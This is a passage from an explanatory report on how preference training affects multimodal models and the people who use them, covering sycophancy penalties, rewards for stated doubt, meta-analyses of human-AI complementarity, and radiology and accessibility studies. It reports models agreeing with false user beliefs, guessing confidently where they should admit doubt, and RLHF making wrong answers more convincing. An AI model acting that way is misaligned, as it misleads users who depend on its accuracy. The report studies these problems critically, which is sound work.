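On these figures, if the user is right in more than about 31 percent of disputes, the model trained only to resist is right less often than the original after the dispute. For the reflecting model, the threshold is 63 percent. An experienced assessor who questions the model only when she has good reason might therefore do better with the original than with either trained model.

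When the researchers trained a version without the reflection step, it accepted only 10 percent of valid corrections. The longer answers with reflection take more time to generate, more than seven and a half minutes for 1,200 questions instead of about two.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited change to the reward. When the user's belief is false, training subtracts a penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with it, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common. In the example of the moving motorcycle, a penalty of 0.2 points keeps agreement at 20 percent of answers instead of letting it rise to 65 percent. Developers would need to know which beliefs are false, or they would also penalize agreement with users who are right. The correction also leaves the original 20 percent in place, which is the larger part of the problem if Yang and colleagues are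 right that most sycophancy comes from earlier stages.

### Rewarding stated doubt

Better labels should also reward admitting uncertainty. Many checkable rewards encourage guessing instead, because "I can't read the number plate" scores 0 while even a wild guess has some chance of scoring 1.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *k* points and an admission of doubt still earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so it should answer only when

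$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 50 percent when *k* is 1 and 75 percent when *k* is 3. Developers can set *k* according to how much harm a wrong answer does. A misread number plate in an insurance report may justify a high *k*, and a wrong guess at the motorcycle's colour a low one. If *k* is too high, the model declines questions it could usually have answered correctly.

The model can also give its best reading together with a stated confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Let *z* be 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be

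$$r = 1 - (c - z)^2$$

The average reward is highest when *c* equals the true probability of being right. A model that is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.6 on average if it always claims certainty and 0.76 if it always states 60 percent. If it can tell the easy plates from the hard ones, and states 90 percent for a half it gets right 90 percent of the time and 30 percent for a half it gets right 30 percent of the time, it averages 0.85. The reward thus favours telling the assessor which readings to check, which a blanket disclaimer would not do.

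This reward is the same whether or not a rater likes the model to express doubt, but it requires questions with known answers. Developers could photograph motorcycles whose number plates they know and blur some of the pictures. For open questions, such as which damage matters to a claim, somebody would still have to judge whether the model's doubt was justified. Training a model to correct false premises is easier, because developers can write questions about objects they know are absent. mDPO's gains on such questions suggest that preference training can teach this.

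## Whether people do better work with multimodal models

A model can give honest, well-grounded answers and still make no difference to the finished work, because the person using it may ignore a right answer or accept a wrong one. To test for complementarity, researchers have to measure how well people perform with the model, without it, and how well the model performs alone.

### Comparing the pair with the better partner

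Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that reported all three results. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. Some measured accuracy and others error rates or quality, so the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*:

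$$g = J\,\frac{M_{\text{pair}} - M_{\text{baseline}}}{SD}$$

*M* is an average score, *SD* is the standard deviation (the spread of the scores), and *J* is a small-sample correction factor slightly below one. If *SD* is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The table breaks down the second comparison.

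| Experiments | Pair minus the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant.

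Whether people and AI did better together depended most on which of them was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. People identified birds from photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

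Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems. If advice improves people's performance somewhat, the pair will beat the better partner whenever that partner is the person. When the AI is better, the advice has to lift people past the AI's level as well. In those experiments, the pair scored 0.74 above the person alone and 0.54 below the AI alone, so people got a little more than half of the benefit they could have had by always following the AI.

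### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of these experiments used older systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and select papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 peer-reviewed papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier set.

The results are similar for generative AI. People using it did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. When each worked alone, AI outperformed people mainly in decisions, and the two did about equally well in creative tasks.

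The estimate for complementarity is less certain than the number of papers suggests, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Removing eight outliers from those 54 shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The agents may also have made mistakes. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90 percent of a sample of screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in 30 papers. The researchers also did their own checks, but only on a small scale.

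The review covers text as well as images. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced. Better models will not necessarily close the gap, however, because they would also do better on their own.

### Finding out whether the advice was right

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

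With feedback, the pair scored 0.12 above the better partner, and without it 0.17 below, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, the gap was wider, with pairs scoring 0.30 above the better partner with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the explained answer was correct.

This compares different studies, and only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations. None of the papers assigned only some participants to receive feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

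If the explanation is right, it matters a lot for work with images, where people can use a model for years without the feedback that would show them when to doubt it. A radiologist may learn only months later, or never, that a draft report missed a nodule. An insurance assessor rarely discovers that a report listed an old scratch as new damage.

### Radiologists who edit a draft

Radiology offers some of the best evidence on vision-language models at work, because radiologists write reports that other specialists can check. Flamingo-CXR, a Google model, writes reports from chest X-rays. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look for errors in the model's reports and in clinicians' original reports. In cases from ordinary hospital care, the share of reports with clinically significant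 errors was as follows.

| | Human report has an error | Human report has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI report has an error | 24.8% | 22.8% | 47.6% |
| AI report has none | 14.0% | 38.4% | 52.4% |
| Total | 38.8% | 61.2% | 100% |

Someone who always knew which of the two reports to trust could have cut the share with errors from 38.8 percent to 24.8 percent, which is the share of cases where both reports contained an error. If the errors were independent, that share would be about 18 percent. The raters may have unfairly marked some findings in the human reports as errors, because the original radiologists could refer to earlier scans that the raters did not have.

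*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same project, describes the test of collaboration. Sixteen radiologists in India marked passages they disagreed with in the AI's reports and wrote replacements. The researchers inserted the replacements, and other radiologists compared the edited reports with the original human ones. At least one of two raters found the edited report as good as the human one or better in 80 percent of the Indian cases and 66 percent of the American intensive-care cases. For the same drafts without edits, the figures were 63 and 54 percent.

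This standard is easy to meet. If two raters judged independently and each preferred the original 45 percent of the time, both would prefer it in only 20 percent of cases, so the edited report would still score 80 percent. The edited drafts also benefited from a second radiologist, while nobody edited the original reports. Tanno and colleagues did not measure whether editing a draft saves time.

### Speed and quality in daily practice

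Two later projects measured how quickly people worked in hospitals. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited a draft report from the model Janus-Pro-CXR and another wrote a report without it. The radiologists with drafts were 18 percent faster, and experts scored their reports' quality at 4.36 on average, against 4.12 for the others.

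The experts' preferences also suggest complementarity. At least three of them preferred the AI's unedited report to the unassisted junior's in 30 percent of cases, and preferred the assisted junior's report to the unassisted junior's in 54 percent. The juniors apparently wrote better reports than the model and improved further with its help, which fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. But the experts were judging reports, and a well-phrased report can score highly even if it misses something.

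*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 readings that radiologists in an American hospital system did with AI drafts to the same number from before they started using the drafts. Reporting took 15.5 percent less time with the drafts. Their colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had used the model, and found no difference in accuracy. The radiologists edited the drafts, and the median change was 31 percent of the draft's word count in chest reports and 63 percent in reports on other parts of the body.

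The study was not randomized, but a control group of radiologists without the model showed no similar speed-up. A draft may prevent some mistakes and introduce others, which would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

Studies in less natural settings found larger time savings. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes an experiment in which AI drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays by 42 percent. According to HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*, a check of 258 cases from the experiment showed that readers also found 87.4 percent of pleural lesions instead of 77.7 percent. The experiment's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported needing half as long to read a CT scan, but the evaluation covered their impressions and did not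 test diagnostic accuracy.

| Study | Time without AI | Time with AI | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 148 s | 121 s | Higher expert ratings |
| Huang and colleagues | 189 s | 160 s | No difference in accuracy |
| Experiment described by HospiMedica | 34 s | 20 s | More lesions found |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | 26 min | 13 min | Accuracy not tested |

A model can also help radiologists even when they would do better to accept its answers. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), radiologists were more accurate when an AI had filled in a structured report for them, but the AI alone was more accurate than they were with its help. They all used the AI in their last session, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

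### When radiologists accept the AI's mistakes

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Measuring time savings and user satisfaction cannot detect it, because accepting an error is fast and may not feel like a mistake.

In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches with AI drafts. Their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they accepted rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent. An accepted draft was one the radiologist approved without changes, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The radiologists may have learned which drafts they could trust, or they may have started checking less carefully. Researchers would need to know how many accepted drafts were wrong to tell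 which explanation is right.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited simulated drafts, half of which contained one to three planted errors. Because the researchers knew where the errors were, they could check whether any remained in the finished reports.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can sharply reduce radiologists' accuracy, even among the most experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The suggestions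 were probably wrong more often than a hospital would accept.

An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a finding. In these cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases they detected) fell from 71 to 39 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less often and for less time.

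*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened reading time only when it had found nothing, from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Spending less time on these images is sensible if the AI rarely misses anything, but otherwise people spend less time on the images that need a second look.

These mammography systems gave ratings or marks, not written reports. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes over-reliance worse, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly.

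### A description the user cannot check

A radiologist who doubts a draft can look at the scan, but a blind person who asks a visual assistant to describe a photograph often can't check the answer against the image. Suppose she photographs a medicine bottle and asks for the dose. The label is blurred, but the model replies, "The label says to take two tablets twice a day." The reply is clear and plausible, and nothing in it shows that the model guessed. Asking the same model again may produce the same guess.

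Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues point out that users can take an output's fluency as evidence that it is correct. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* argue that expertise helps clinicians recognise persuasive but unsound reasoning. Knowing about medicines may likewise help the blind user notice an absurd dose, but not a plausible wrong one.

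The difference between these users changes what preference training can do for them. If a share *p* of descriptions contains an error and the user catches a share *d* of those errors, the share that remains is

$$p\,(1-d)$$

Suppose training reduces the share of descriptions with errors from 20 to 12 percent but makes the remaining errors harder to spot, so that a sighted user who used to catch half of the errors now catches only a fifth.

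| User | Errors remaining before training | Errors remaining after training |
|---|---|---|
| Can check the image | 20% × 0.5 = 10% | 12% × 0.8 = 9.6% |
| Cannot check the image | 20% | 12% |

The blind user gets the full benefit of a model with 40 percent fewer errors, but she is still left with more errors than the sighted user, who gains almost nothing from the improvement. She also depends more on the model's answers showing when they are uncertain. If an answer includes a warning that the label is blurred, she can take another photograph or ask a pharmacist.

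### Help that the person did not have before

The case for such an assistant is that its user may otherwise get no description at all. If a model correctly reads 88 of 100 labels for a user who could read none, she gains access to 88. A sighted helper might be more accurate, but waiting for one takes time, and some people would rather not show a stranger their post or medicine.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues required a score for the person alone and for the AI alone, and they acknowledge that this excludes tasks that one or both could not do without the other. For example, a blind person choosing clothes for an interview knows the occasion and her own taste, while the model can identify the colours. Neither could finish the job alone, so it makes little sense to compare their joint result with "the better of the two".

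Low-income countries have 1.9 radiologists per million people, compared with 97.9 in high-income countries, according to figures cited by Bai and colleagues. Where patients would otherwise wait days for a specialist, a junior doctor with a fairly good draft may be a large improvement, even if a specialist would have done better.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether their model could flag an unexpected collapsed lung that needed immediate attention. It flagged 24 of 33 such cases. Its flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. The system ran in the background without alerting anyone, so the test shows how much time it could save but doesn't show that patients did better. The nine missed cases would be dangerous if radiologists treated an unflagged scan as safe.

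A model can help people who are better at the task than it is. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that GPT-4V did slightly worse than a junior reader on ultrasound images of kidney cysts, but using GPT-4V brought junior readers' performance closer to that of a senior reader.

### Designing pictures and sharing a screen

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found its most encouraging results in tasks that involve creating something, as designers do when they use image generators. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in routine detail, but this is a hypothesis. The results are also averaged over all kinds of creative work, so they are weak evidence about any one image generator.

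The choice of measure also matters. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that generative AI made individual work more creative but different people's work more alike. Preference training could increase this similarity, since image models trained on PickScore without a penalty converged on a single style. A study in which designers only rated their own posters would miss this effect, which appears only across many posters.

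When a person shares control with an agent that clicks and types on a screen, the main question is who should do which part. Suppose an agent books a train in 20 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. It completes the booking without a mistake only 82 percent of the time. The user could approve every step, but by the fifteenth request she may be clicking "yes" without reading. If she instead checks the date, destination and price just before payment, she can catch the most important mistakes while they are still easy to undo.

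Some evidence supports dividing work in this way, though it is not specific to screens. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better relative to the stronger partner alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Researchers may also have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide.

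Speed and satisfaction would again be poor measures on their own. A user may give a good rating to an agent that quickly books the wrong train if she rates it before she travels. The longer-term effect on users' skills also matters. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that generative AI without safeguards can harm high-school students' learning of mathematics, and a person who always leaves a task to an agent may likewise become worse at noticing its mistakes.

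### Whether preference training made the difference

To isolate the effect of preference training, a study has to compare people's work with the same model before and after that training. The radiology studies compare people with and without a model, so they cannot show what any stage of its training contributed. Several of the models did not obviously depend on preference training. Bai and colleagues built Janus-Pro-CXR by supervised fine-tuning on X-rays and reports, Tanno and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo on radiology data, and Huang and colleagues trained their model on their own hospital system's records.

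Bai and colleagues' results suggest that specialised data can matter more than general training. In a separate test on 300 past cases, experts gave reports from the researchers' one-billion-parameter model an average of 3.22 points, compared with 1.70 for reports from the much larger GPT-4o. However, the experts could easily recognise GPT-4o's style, which may have influenced their scores.

The meta-analyses do not answer the question either, because they compare people, AI systems and human-AI pairs, not stages of training. Among multimodal systems, the work on Moshi comes closer, because raters compared the model before and after preference training. But they judged how good the conversation was, and nobody used the model for a task with a right or wrong result.

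The closest comparisons of people's work use text. CollabLLM's users were more satisfied and finished sooner than users of the base model, but they rated their own documents. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. Both results can hold for the same model. For example, a radiologist might finish sooner with a preference-trained assistant and like it better, but overlook more of its mistakes. If a study recorded only her time and satisfaction, the training would appear successful.
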